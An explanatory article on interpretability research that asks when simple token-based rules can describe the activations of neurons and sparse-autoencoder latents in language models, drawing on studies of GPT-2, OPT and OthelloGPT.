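# Language-model features that local token rules cannot reproduce

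## What a token rule is and the ways it can fail

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside such a network, often by picking a single value from its internal state, recording it over many texts, and looking for a description of when it is high. Sometimes a description in terms of nearby words is enough. For example, a value might be high on "then" whenever "If" came earlier. Other values fit no such description, and then it is hard to tell whether they track something more abstract than words or are simply messy.

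### Inside the model

A model takes in text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones ("idae" may be the last token of "Gekkonidae"). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. A typical layer has two parts. The attention part computes, at each token, a weight for every earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, so a word fifty tokens back can affect the current token's list. The other part processes each token's list separately and contains the neurons, each of which computes one number. In GPT-style models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a neuron's value at a token depends on that token and the ones before it.

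Neurons would be the natural thing to describe, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires for several unrelated reasons. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, show one that reacts to a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase with nothing in common. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. If x is the state at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

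x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where the d's are fixed directions, b is a constant, and nearly all the z's are zero at any one token. Each item of the dictionary is a latent, and its z is the latent's activation. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and keeps the number of non-zero z's small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did the latter by keeping only the k largest z's, and trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes latents as "highly monosemantic", that is, with one reason for firing each. Gao and colleagues were more guarded about their own: a large fraction of the places where the GPT-4 latents fired did not yet fit a single meaning.

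A *unit* is a neuron, a latent, or any other single number that can be read from the model's internal state. Its value at one token is its activation, and it fires when its activation passes a threshold chosen by the researcher. Foote and colleagues set the threshold at half the unit's highest activation in the training data. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which studies a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, sets it at a tenth.

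### Three kinds of token rule

A token rule predicts a unit's activation from the identity of particular tokens, so a person can read it and a program can run it on any text.

The simplest kind is the n-gram rule, which matches a fixed run of adjacent tokens, sometimes with wildcards that any token can fill. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and two short n-grams cover it. A skip-gram rule drops the fixed spacing and matches when the current token is B and A appeared anywhere earlier. The "If" and "then" pattern is a real example. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found it in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and reported it in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*.

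A token graph gathers many patterns into one branching structure, with the activating tokens at one end and the earlier tokens they need hanging off them. One graph in *Neuron to Graph* belongs to a neuron that fires on "except" after words such as "everyone". (So the caption has it; the body of the same paper puts the two words the other way round.)

A shallow tree is a decision tree with few levels, each of which tests one token or one simple property. A tree for the "don't stop" unit might check whether the current token is "stop" and, if so, whether the previous one is "don't". Singh and colleagues use trees four levels deep, in which a path to a high activation can amount to "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine". *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports that even smaller trees, with four end points, predict hidden neurons fairly well.

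Token graphs come from a procedure called Neuron to Graph (N2G). *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a shorter and earlier paper, gives the plainest account of it. The procedure starts from texts on which the unit fires strongly. In each text it finds the token with the highest activation, removes everything else, and adds the preceding tokens back one by one until at least half the activation returns. It then masks each remaining token in turn. A token's importance is 1 minus the ratio of masked to unmasked activation, so a token whose masking takes the activation from 8 to 2 has importance 0.75. A second language model, BERT, proposes substitutes for the important tokens, which gives more examples to learn from. N2G then stores each pattern as a path that runs backwards from the firing token, with placeholders wherever any token will do.

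The finished graph is easy to misread because the drawing leaves out the placeholders. Each placeholder matches exactly one token, so a stored path fixes the distance between its important tokens. The drawing may show "If" leading to "then", but the program behind it matches the pair only at distances that occurred in its examples. Still, N2G takes little compute and remains in use. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to latents that encode whole steps of a model's reasoning.

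### Scoring a rule

Researchers score a rule by running it and the unit on the same new text and comparing where each one fires. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the rule predicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

In an invented text of 1,000 tokens, the unit fires 20 times. The rule predicts 25 firings and gets 15 of them right, so precision is 15/25 = 0.60, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Plain accuracy would be close to useless here because the rule, with ten false alarms and five misses, is right on 98.5% of tokens, while a rule that never predicted a firing would be right on 98%. Foote and colleagues score firing and non-firing tokens separately because non-firing tokens are so much more common.

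Low precision shows that a rule is too broad, and low recall shows that it is too narrow. If the rule for the "don't stop" unit is just "stop", recall is perfect but precision is poor, because most uses of "stop" don't activate the unit. Gao and colleagues warn that such over-broad explanations create an illusion of interpretability, and that the problem gets worse as latents become more specific. A rule that memorises whole phrases is nearly always right when it predicts a firing, but its recall is low because it rarely predicts one.

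The choice of test text also affects these numbers considerably. Friedman and colleagues test their rules on equal numbers of passages where the unit is at its strongest and passages where it is silent. If the invented rule kept its recall of 0.75 on a sample split evenly between active and silent tokens, its precision would rise from 0.60 to about 0.99 and its F1 from 0.67 to 0.85, because it raises a false alarm on only 10 of the 980 silent tokens, about 1%. F1 scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers chose their test texts and thresholds the same way. All three measures also ignore how strongly the unit fires once it passes the threshold.

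### What "cannot reproduce" means

In principle, a token rule can copy any unit. A unit's activation is a deterministic function of a finite text, so a table with one row for every possible text would always give the right value. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats an entire model similarly, showing that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its present one) with on the order of T^K states. *On the Power of Decision Trees in Auto-Regressive Language Modeling* (2024) also shows that any function of k tokens can be computed by a decision tree whose size grows as the vocabulary size to the power k.

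The problem with the table is its size, which is about 10^300 rows for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 64. Most of those rows are gibberish that no one will write, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests T × b^(K−1) as a more sensible count, where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window length, and b is the number of grammatical and sensible continuations at each step. Even if b is only 10, that leaves 5 × 10^67 rows.

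So saying that a token rule cannot reproduce a unit has to mean, more narrowly, that no table short enough to read, or learnable from the examples at hand, predicts the unit on new text. Both readability and learnability are matters of degree. Friedman and colleagues find that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the attention latents in GPT-2 small well, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a list of 100 rules is a description or already a lookup table. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten texts, and Gao and colleagues from at most 16 firings. If a rule learned from ten texts fails to predict a unit, the same kind of rule learned from ten thousand might succeed.

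### Four reasons for failure

A token rule may fail because the deciding tokens lie outside its window. In one passage where Friedman and colleagues observed the "then" unit, eight words and a comma separate "If" from "then". A rule limited to the previous five tokens cannot distinguish this "then" from one with no "If" before it. This is a failure of *range*, and the unit need not be sophisticated, since a skip-gram rule based on "If" and "then" succeeds.

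A different problem, *abstraction*, arises when the deciding property has no fixed wording. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which presents a structured language for describing units, distinguishes four levels of abstraction: the exact string "color", the forms of the word ("colors", "coloring"), the category (red, blue), and a category within a context, which includes "Green Party" but not "green apple". A token rule can list the forms of a word and, with enough effort, the members of a category. It can't capture the context this way, because the token "green" is the same in both phrases. Listing also helps little with the example in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model backtracking halfway through a problem. The word "wait" often signals backtracking, but it is missing from "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and appears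 in "Please wait by the entrance", where there is no backtracking.

Wang and colleagues also tried to count such units. They drew 1,000 latents at random from a conventional sparse autoencoder on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, and examined ten texts on which each latent fired strongly. For 17.2% of the latents, at least six of the ten texts shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for. The other 82.8% include both latents with a good surface rule and latents whose texts share nothing, so they can't all be counted as word detectors.

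How abstract a unit looks depends partly on the terms the rule can use. Singh and colleagues' trees test squares on the Othello board, although the model receives only a list of moves. These trees account for more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Who owns a square can depend on many earlier moves, since discs change sides throughout the game, so a tree with four tests on the moves themselves would probably do much worse on the same neurons.

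A rule can also predict every firing of a unit without capturing the unit's *output role*, which is its effect on the model's next-token probabilities or later text. Suppose two latents both fire on every opening quotation mark and nowhere else, but one makes a person's name more likely as the next token and the other makes a number more likely. The same rule has an F1 of 1.0 for both latents and omits the only difference between them. To see a unit's output role, researchers have to intervene on the unit, for example by ablation (setting it to zero) or steering (forcing it to a chosen value), and observe how the output changes.

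The last possibility is *poor fit or noise*. Ten examples may be too few to fit a rule, or the form of the rule may be too small, as when a neuron needs five conditions at once and the tree has room for four. The unit may also have no compact description. A rule can handle several meanings, as with the Dutch, English and Swedish neuron, whose graph has three separate pieces, but no readable rule could cover hundreds of unrelated triggers. Some of the noise can also come from the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues compared an older autoencoder design with one that keeps only the k largest activations, using the same language model, the same number of latents and similar sparsity. With the newer design, the recall of N2G rules rose by more than half and precision fell only slightly. They take this as evidence that the older design produces more spurious firings.

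Researchers often treat a unit's range, abstraction and output role as signs of depth, meaning that the unit belongs to a later and more meaningful stage of the model's processing. Foote and colleagues, for example, attribute their lower scores in later layers to more abstract concepts and longer contexts. Friedman and colleagues see a similar decline for skip-gram rules, but suggest that the dictionary of latents may have divided the model's state into the wrong pieces. F1 scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The pair of sentences about waiting suggests a better test, which is to vary the wording and the meaning in turn, holding the other fixed, and see which change affects the unit's activation.

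## Scores that fall with depth in two early tests

### A graph for every neuron

Foote and colleagues based their claim about abstract later layers on a small model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. N2G built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in about 48 hours on one graphics card. The model uses the SoLU activation function, which discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and so tends to produce neurons with a single meaning. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that token rules should fit these neurons more easily than those of an ordinary model.

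For each neuron, they took the 20 passages of training text, each 1,024 tokens long, in which the neuron reached its highest activations. They built the graph from ten of the passages and tested it on the other ten. For comparison, they built two cruder rules from the same material. A token lookup ignores context and predicts a firing on any token that set the neuron off in the first ten passages. A five-token lookup also requires the five preceding tokens to match, so it predicts a firing only on a run of six tokens that it has already met. These are the average scores in each layer:

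| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup precision | Token lookup recall | Five-token lookup precision | Five-token lookup recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
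| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

(The F1 column averages the F1 scores of individual neurons. This is why it is lower than the F1 of the average precision and recall, which would be 0.75 in layer 0 and 0.49 in layer 5.)

The table suggests that the decline has more to do with context than with vocabulary. Foote and colleagues attribute it partly to abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express. If that were the main reason, ten passages should be too few to learn a late neuron's vocabulary. But the token lookup still has a recall of 0.81 in the last layer, so on average about four in five firings fall on tokens that had already activated the neuron in the ten passages used to build the lookup. The lookup doesn't distinguish the occurrences of those tokens that activate the neuron from those that don't,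 and at a precision of 0.20, about four in five of its predictions are wrong. N2G adds context and nearly doubles that precision, but it still misses many firings. These results don't rule out abstraction, because a neuron that tracks the topic of a passage and fires on its commas and articles would produce similar numbers.

The five-token lookup results are harder to reconcile with the abstract reading. Recall doubles between the first layer and the last, with most of the rise in the last layer. Foote and colleagues suggest that early neurons need fewer than five tokens of context, so the lookup requires matches on tokens that don't matter, while later neurons need longer and more specific context. That may be right, but a neuron that recognised an idea in any wording would rarely fire twice on the same six tokens, yet about a quarter of the firings in layer 5 repeat a run from the first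 ten passages word for word. Some of these neurons may respond to stock phrases, or their top passages may contain the same boilerplate.

### How much context a neuron needs

Foote and colleagues also directly measured how much context neurons need. They removed the preceding text one token at a time and recorded the activation at the firing token. They call the resulting curve an activation trajectory. When they averaged the curves of 100 neurons in each layer, they found that the average curve was shallower in later layers. This means that neurons in later layers typically need more preceding text to reach the same share of their activation.

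The averages are smooth, but a single neuron's curve usually jumps sharply where an important token enters or leaves. One neuron in layer 4 needs the five tokens of "category: reptiles", and its activation also jumps wherever the token "idae" (as in "Gekkonidae", the gecko family) occurs further back, at varying distances. This neuron needs a long context, but it depends only on literal tokens, so a skip-gram rule might describe it well. N2G would do worse because a listing with "idae" at a new distance would match none of its stored paths.

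A neuron in a late layer can still have a simple graph. Foote and colleagues compared graphs automatically and found 60 pairs of neurons whose firing tokens and context tokens overlapped by more than 90%. In one pair, a layer 1 neuron and a layer 4 neuron have identical graphs. Each graph comes from only ten passages, so the two neurons may behave differently on other text.

### Other reasons for the decline

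Several features of the test could lower the scores of later layers even if those layers contained nothing abstract. One is the small number of passages, which matters more for late neurons if they fire in more varied circumstances. The amount of data made a large difference in Othello, where Singh and colleagues trained decision trees on 60 to 30,000 games. The number of neurons that the trees described well grew until about 6,000 games, then nearly leveled off.

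N2G's exact matching is probably the more serious problem. A rule with fixed distances between tokens needs a separate path for every spacing, and longer contexts allow more spacings. The trajectories show that context grows with depth, so this limitation alone would make scores fall with depth, whether or not the neurons track concepts.

The choice of passages has a less clear effect on the trend. All 20 passages come from the top of the neuron's range, and a firing counts only above half the maximum, so the test leaves out the neuron's behavior at lower activations. A neuron with one clear trigger at its peak and a mix of others below it would get a good score. This makes the graphs look better than they are, but the table doesn't show whether the effect is larger in early layers than in late ones.

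The scoring raises a similar doubt. Foote and colleagues write that they computed the scores only on tokens that made the neuron fire. If that were literally true, every predicted firing would be correct and precision would always be 1, so they presumably mean their separate scores for the firing class. Even so, the neuron fires strongly in every test passage, so the scores leave out the false positives a graph would produce in ordinary text, where the same words appear in passages unrelated to the neuron.

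### The same method on latents

Gao and colleagues changed some of these conditions in 2024, when they applied a version of N2G to the latents of GPT-2 small. They built each rule from up to 16 randomly chosen firings, including weak ones, and used another 16 to measure recall. As in the original procedure, they cut each text down to the shortest stretch that kept at least half the activation and looked for positions where a wildcard could replace the token. They also inserted a padding token at the beginning to check whether the latent depended on absolute position, meaning the token's distance from the start of the text.

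The rules generally fitted better when the dictionary had more latents and when fewer of them were active at each token. The exception was a dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active at each token. It scored well because many of its latents fire so often that almost any prediction of a firing is correct.

Most of this work concerned layer 8 of the model's 12, but Gao and colleagues also compared layers, using dictionaries of 32,768 latents with 32 active. Again, token patterns explained latents in the earlier layers better. The later layers did better on two other measures. On 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering properties such as the language of a text, the best single latent for each task tended to predict the answer more accurately in later layers. Ablating a later latent also changed the probabilities of fewer next tokens. One wouldn't expect the later latents to do better on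 either measure if they were simply noisier. But the classification result depends on the best latent for each task, so it is little evidence about a typical one.

Some latents also fire on many more different tokens than a sample of 16 firings can include. Gao and colleagues computed an effective number of tokens for each latent, which equals k when the latent is equally active on k tokens. In one group, about a quarter of the latents, this number was always below 100, while in the rest it sometimes reached 1,000. Precision varied widely between individual latents, from 0.97 for one rule to 0.06 for another.

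Gao and colleagues also tried a more demanding test, which takes the strength of each firing into account. They used the rules to simulate the latents' activations and then ran the language model on the simulated values. If s is the activation that a rule predicts and a is the true one, they multiply s by

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

where E is an average over training tokens. This is the constant that makes the average squared error, E[(a − cs)²], as small as possible. Suppose a rule predicts 1 wherever it matches, and the latent's true activation is 10 on 60% of those tokens and 0 on the rest. Then c is 6. If the rule were right only 6% of the time, c would be 0.6. An over-broad rule therefore does little harm in this test but also contributes little, and a rule that misses most firings leaves the latent at zero when it should be active.

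The autoencoder uses the scaled values to build a substitute for the model's state at layer 8, and GPT-2 continues from it to predict the next token. The score is the quality of those predictions. The substitute scored better than an account of the model based only on bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens, but worse than the intact model. It improved with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents.

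Bigrams are an easy baseline to beat, and the rules don't explain the whole gap, because an autoencoder copies the state imperfectly even when every latent has its true value. When Gao and colleagues put the copy from their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, the model predicted only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. But they also say that N2G captures only very simple patterns.

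The biggest restriction is that all these texts were 64 tokens long, against 1,024 for Foote and colleagues. Sixty-four tokens may be enough to establish a text's language, but not to introduce a character and return to her three pages later, or to set up most arguments. The autoencoders were also trained on 64-token texts, so training didn't reward latents for anything that takes hundreds of tokens to establish. Gao and colleagues concede that this length is potentially too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. The test therefore leaves out most of the units whose dependence on distant tokens would keep token rules from reproducing them.

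Two more recent studies show that rule scores also depend on other choices. Yang and colleagues compared three sparsity settings for their step-level autoencoder on Qwen models and got the best N2G scores from the loosest one, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues explain that a tight setting forces several distinct reasoning concepts into one latent. Perhaps too many active latents produce spurious firings while too few make unrelated concepts share a latent, in which case the best setting would lie in between. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that 79% of randomly chosen autoencoder units received a rule, but only 26% passed a test on held-out text. The rules usually described only the core of what a unit responded to.

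### Words and positions in OPT

Token rules do describe some neurons in much larger models almost perfectly. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An inactive OPT neuron has an activation of exactly zero, so they didn't have to choose a threshold for when a neuron fires. They called a neuron a token detector if, for some group of at most five tokens, it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of each token and the group accounted for at least 95% of its firings. The rule "the current token is one of these" therefore predicts when the neuron fires with a precision and a recall of at least 0.95.

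The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. One of them fires on forms of "school", and another on "he", "him" and "himself". They are a small minority of the model's neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Each layer's detectors cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but these are mostly different from layer to layer, so together the detectors cover more than 10,000. Over 80% of the detectors also shift the model's internal state away from the tokens that trigger them. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that the model removes information about the current word before predicting the next one. A rule that only describes when a neuron fires would miss this effect.

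Voita and colleagues searched for detectors only in the lower half of each model, where neurons fire rarely. In some of these layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Every neuron in the upper half fired at least once. They suggest that simple word patterns are few enough for the model to give many of them their own neurons, but that there are far too many fine-grained meanings for the upper half to do the same. This fits the decline in N2G scores, but it is a hypothesis, because they did not count what the neurons in the upper half detect.

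The OPT model with 350 million parameters is an exception, with neither the silent neurons nor the narrowly tuned ones. Unlike the others, it normalises its internal state after the attention and neuron parts of each layer instead of before them. If this difference is the cause, an engineering detail with no obvious connection to meaning can determine how well token rules fit.

Other OPT neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and firing:

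I = (1/T) × Σ [ f(p) log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions (2,048), f(p) is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, f is its overall firing rate, and the sum runs over all positions. A neuron scores 0 if it fires equally often at every position, and log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms) if it always fires in the first half of the window and never in the second. Voita and colleagues kept every neuron that scored above 0.05.

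The clearest positional neurons fire at every position within certain ranges and at none outside them, whether the text is a Wikipedia article, a mathematics problem or computer code. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together cover every position, and none is redundant. The positional neurons in larger models are coarser. Positional neurons even appeared in a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without explicit information about position.

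A rule about token identity can reproduce a positional neuron only by counting back to the start of the text through hundreds of wildcards. But a description such as "fires between positions 200 and 350" would be complete and shorter than most token rules. Because these neurons are not noisy and do not depend on what the text means, they are the clearest evidence that a token rule can fail simply because it refers to tokens instead of positions. GPT-2 small has similar units. In every layer-8 dictionary that Gao and colleagues examined by hand, one of the two latents that fired most often grew more active later in the text, and the other was more active near the beginning.

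### Decision trees and Othello

Decision trees can test properties other than tokens, and the effect of doing so is easy to see in Othello, because a researcher can compute the true state of the board after every move. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) used no trees and compared neurons in an eight-layer model with board patterns, the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. They found 610 neurons that each matched a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 relevant patterns at that accuracy, while layers 0 to 2 contained no significant number of pattern neurons. Lin and colleagues also noticed "clock neurons", which depend more on how many moves the players have made than on which ones, much like the positional neurons in OPT.

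Singh and colleagues, whose four-level trees test the squares of the board, found a similar distribution, with the rule-like neurons concentrated in layers 5 and 6. To check that the trees captured something the model uses, they replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values. In a more specific test, they picked a pattern that makes a given move legal and ablated the neurons whose trees responded to it. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, about ten times the rate in positions where a different pattern did (0.76%). The move kept more than 1% of its probability in the great majority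 of positions, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

In these two studies, simple rules fit later layers better than earlier ones, probably because the rules describe squares and lines of discs. The early layers are still computing which player owns each square, and the later layers use the result to determine which moves are legal.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reports the opposite trend in a six-layer model that plays on a smaller, 6 × 6 board. Zhang fitted trees to the latents of sparse autoencoders and to the units of transcoders, which are similar sparse networks trained to reproduce what the neuron part of a layer does. The trees could be up to ten levels deep and drew on about 700 yes-or-no descriptors, including the latest moves and the squares that they flipped as well as the state of the board. The share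 of units with an F1 above 0.99 falls steeply with depth. But the thesis also gives counts for a cutoff of 0.90, and converting them to percentages changes the picture:

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
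| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

At the lower cutoff, the transcoder's share drops until layer 3 and then recovers, and the autoencoder's share rises before it falls. So only the share of near-perfect fits declines steadily. Zhang warns that most of the moderate fits in the transcoder's last layer come from deep, complicated trees that a person can't really understand, which is a fair reason to prefer the stricter cutoff. But the stricter cutoff doesn't distinguish units that take a large tree to describe from units that no tree describes, and counts both as failures.

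Zhang also asked whether the trees or the descriptors caused the failures. A random forest combines many trees and can represent more complicated conditions than one tree, so a large improvement from using forests would have suggested that the single trees were the problem. Zhang concluded that a single tree was adequate for more than 70% of units (evidently by a looser standard than 0.99), and that 13% to 20% of units lacked suitable descriptors. Better descriptors might work for some of these units, but others may be part of computations that no single unit carries out. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes attention layers that copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, and suggests that the results may be mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules.

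## Repetition, absence and counting

The positional neurons in OPT have a short, exact description that no readable token rule can express. So do some units that depend on particular words. Such a unit may fire when a word has occurred before, is missing, or has occurred often enough.

### Repeated sequences

Foote and colleagues searched their token graphs for any that had the same token among both the firing tokens and the context tokens, and found many neurons that fire on repeated words. One of them fires on many apparently unrelated tokens, as long as each is part of a sequence that has already occurred, as in "ab…ab". This neuron resembles an induction head, a well-known type of attention head. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. After "abc…ab", an induction head raises the probability that the next token is "c".

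A token graph has to store the neuron's behaviour as literal tokens, with a separate entry for every pair of a and b. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, which has 50,257 tokens, that makes 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, entries. N2G's fixed distances would multiply that number further. If the rule may use variables, it fits on one line:

fire at position t if, for some earlier position s, x(s) = x(t) and x(s−1) = x(t−1)

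Here x(t) is the token at position t. The rule applies to every pair of tokens at every distance, including pairs that nobody has written down.

A graph built from ten passages contains only a few of the possible pairs, so it would probably miss most of the neuron's firings on new text, even if a person could guess the general pattern from it. Someone who saw only the neuron's list of tokens could also easily mistake it for a polysemantic neuron with hundreds of unrelated triggers.

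Foote and colleagues suggest that future versions of N2G could match abstract concepts instead of exact tokens, for example by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for related words. That should help with a neuron that fires on names of colours, but it would do little for this neuron, because a and b don't have to be related to each other or to any other pair. The rule needs a way to state that two tokens are the same.

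### The "board" latent

A unit can also combine a variable with a fixed word. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a latent in the second layer of a two-layer model that fires on any token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the latent fires on the later "black" and makes "board" more likely to come next. A literal list would need about 50,000 entries, one for each token that could come before "board".

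To check this description, Kissane and colleagues wrote a proxy, a short program that flags every token matching the pattern, and compared it with the latent. When the latent fired strongly, the proxy nearly always flagged the token too, but many of the latent's weak firings were on tokens the proxy did not flag. Some of these were looser repetitions that the program was too strict to catch. They also suspect that their dictionary of roughly 16,000 latents is too small, so that patterns without a latent of their own show up as weak activity in others.

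They then looked for the opposite error, where the proxy matched but the latent did not activate. They found 68 cases in a million tokens, read them all, and judged that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because a stronger repetition in the text pointed to another token. In one case, from a computer program, "on" comes before "Board" in one line and before "Challenge", "Offer" and "Adjourn" in later ones, so by then "Board" is only one of several words that might follow "on".

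These exceptions suggest that the proxy is slightly too simple and that the latent also depends on what else has followed the same token. The evidence is limited, though, because recall can't be calculated from the 68 misses without the total number of matches, and because it is easier to find a good reason for a latent not activating when one already knows that it didn't.

Two other tests are more convincing because they separate repetition from meaning. In random text that repeats itself, the latent fires only where the repetition leads to "board", so it isn't a general detector of repeated sequences. Kissane and colleagues also wrote a sentence in which a student runs her fingernails down "a chalk". The model confidently predicts "board", but the latent doesn't fire. If the sentence mentions a chalkboard earlier, the latent fires at the second "chalk". It therefore responds to the literal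 repetition rather than to the other context that makes "board" the obvious word.

Both the latent's inputs and its effects fit this account. One induction head explains 94% of the variance in the latent's activation, and when the latent fires strongly, almost all of the contribution comes from earlier "board" tokens. When Kissane and colleagues ablated the latent, 82% of the resulting damage to the model's predictions occurred where "board" was the correct next token.

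The same induction head is the main source of 586 latents in this dictionary. Kissane and colleagues tested each latent on texts containing the token it most promotes, checking that it did not fire before the token's first appearance in a given pair and that it fired when the pair's first token appeared again. Of the 586 latents, 450 fired on more than 60% of the occasions when they should have, compared with 3 of 500 latents that had little to do with the head. This autoencoder has therefore divided the rule into hundreds of latents, each with its own fixed b, whereas Foote's neuron seems to cover many pairs ab at once with a similar rule. Covering every possible b could take one latent for each token in the vocabulary.

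### From attention weights to rules

Friedman and colleagues derived rules from the weights of GPT-2 small rather than only collecting examples. Their derivation starts with how an attention head compares the model's state at the current token with its state at each earlier token. Both states are approximately sums of latents, so the comparison is a sum over pairs of latents. In each pair, the latent from the current token is called the query, and the latent from the earlier token is called the key.

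Let z_q(t) be the activation of latent q at position t. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, the match between the current position t and position i is

S(t, i) = Σ_q Σ_k z_q(t) × z_k(i) × A(q, k)

The number A(q, k) measures how strongly query q draws attention to key k. The head turns these matches into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1:

a(t, i) = exp(S(t, i)) / Σ_j exp(S(t, j))

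Here j runs over all positions up to t. An output latent, meaning a latent of the autoencoder trained on what the head produces, then has the activation

max(0, Σ_i a(t, i) × Σ_k z_k(i) × V(k))

V(k) measures how much key k raises the output latent once the head attends to it. Neither A nor V depends on the text. If d_q and d_k are the dictionary directions of the two latents, u is the direction that reads off the output latent, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's trained matrices, then

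A(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k and V(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

If A(q, k) is high and V(k) is positive, the output latent tends to fire on q when k came earlier, which is a skip-gram rule. A key with a high A but a negative V gives an absence rule, since its presence anywhere earlier in the text can stop the latent from firing. Counting is possible because the attention weights have a fixed total. Several copies of a key take a larger share of that total than one copy, and the more weight goes to keys that raise the latent, the less is left for keys that lower it.

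In the first layer, the queries and keys correspond to tokens. In later layers, they are latents that may themselves need explaining, so a skip-gram rule in those layers is not strictly a token rule.

The input dictionary has 24,576 latents, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output latent, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 keys with the highest V and the 100 queries that attend most strongly to each of those keys. They then ranked the remaining 10,000 pairs either by the size of A × V or by how much a small change in the pair's attention score would alter the output latent on some training texts. The second ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but somewhat lower precision. The final description is a list of pairs that predicts the output latent will fire if any pair matches.

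For the test, they trained a separate autoencoder of 2,048 latents on each of the model's 144 heads and drew 100 latents at random from each. Each latent's balanced sample had the 100 text openings that activated it most and 100 that did not activate it, half for fitting and half for evaluation. (The appendix gives 150 of each, split three ways, which also leaves about 50 of each for the test.) The finding that around 100 rules describe most latents well comes from this test. Latents in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules still fitted them less well.

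The list of token pairs is sometimes very short, as with "If" and "then". Another latent in the first layer fires in texts about cars, and its rules pair keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such as "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate". This list is longer, but the rules are of the same kind because each pair works independently of the others.

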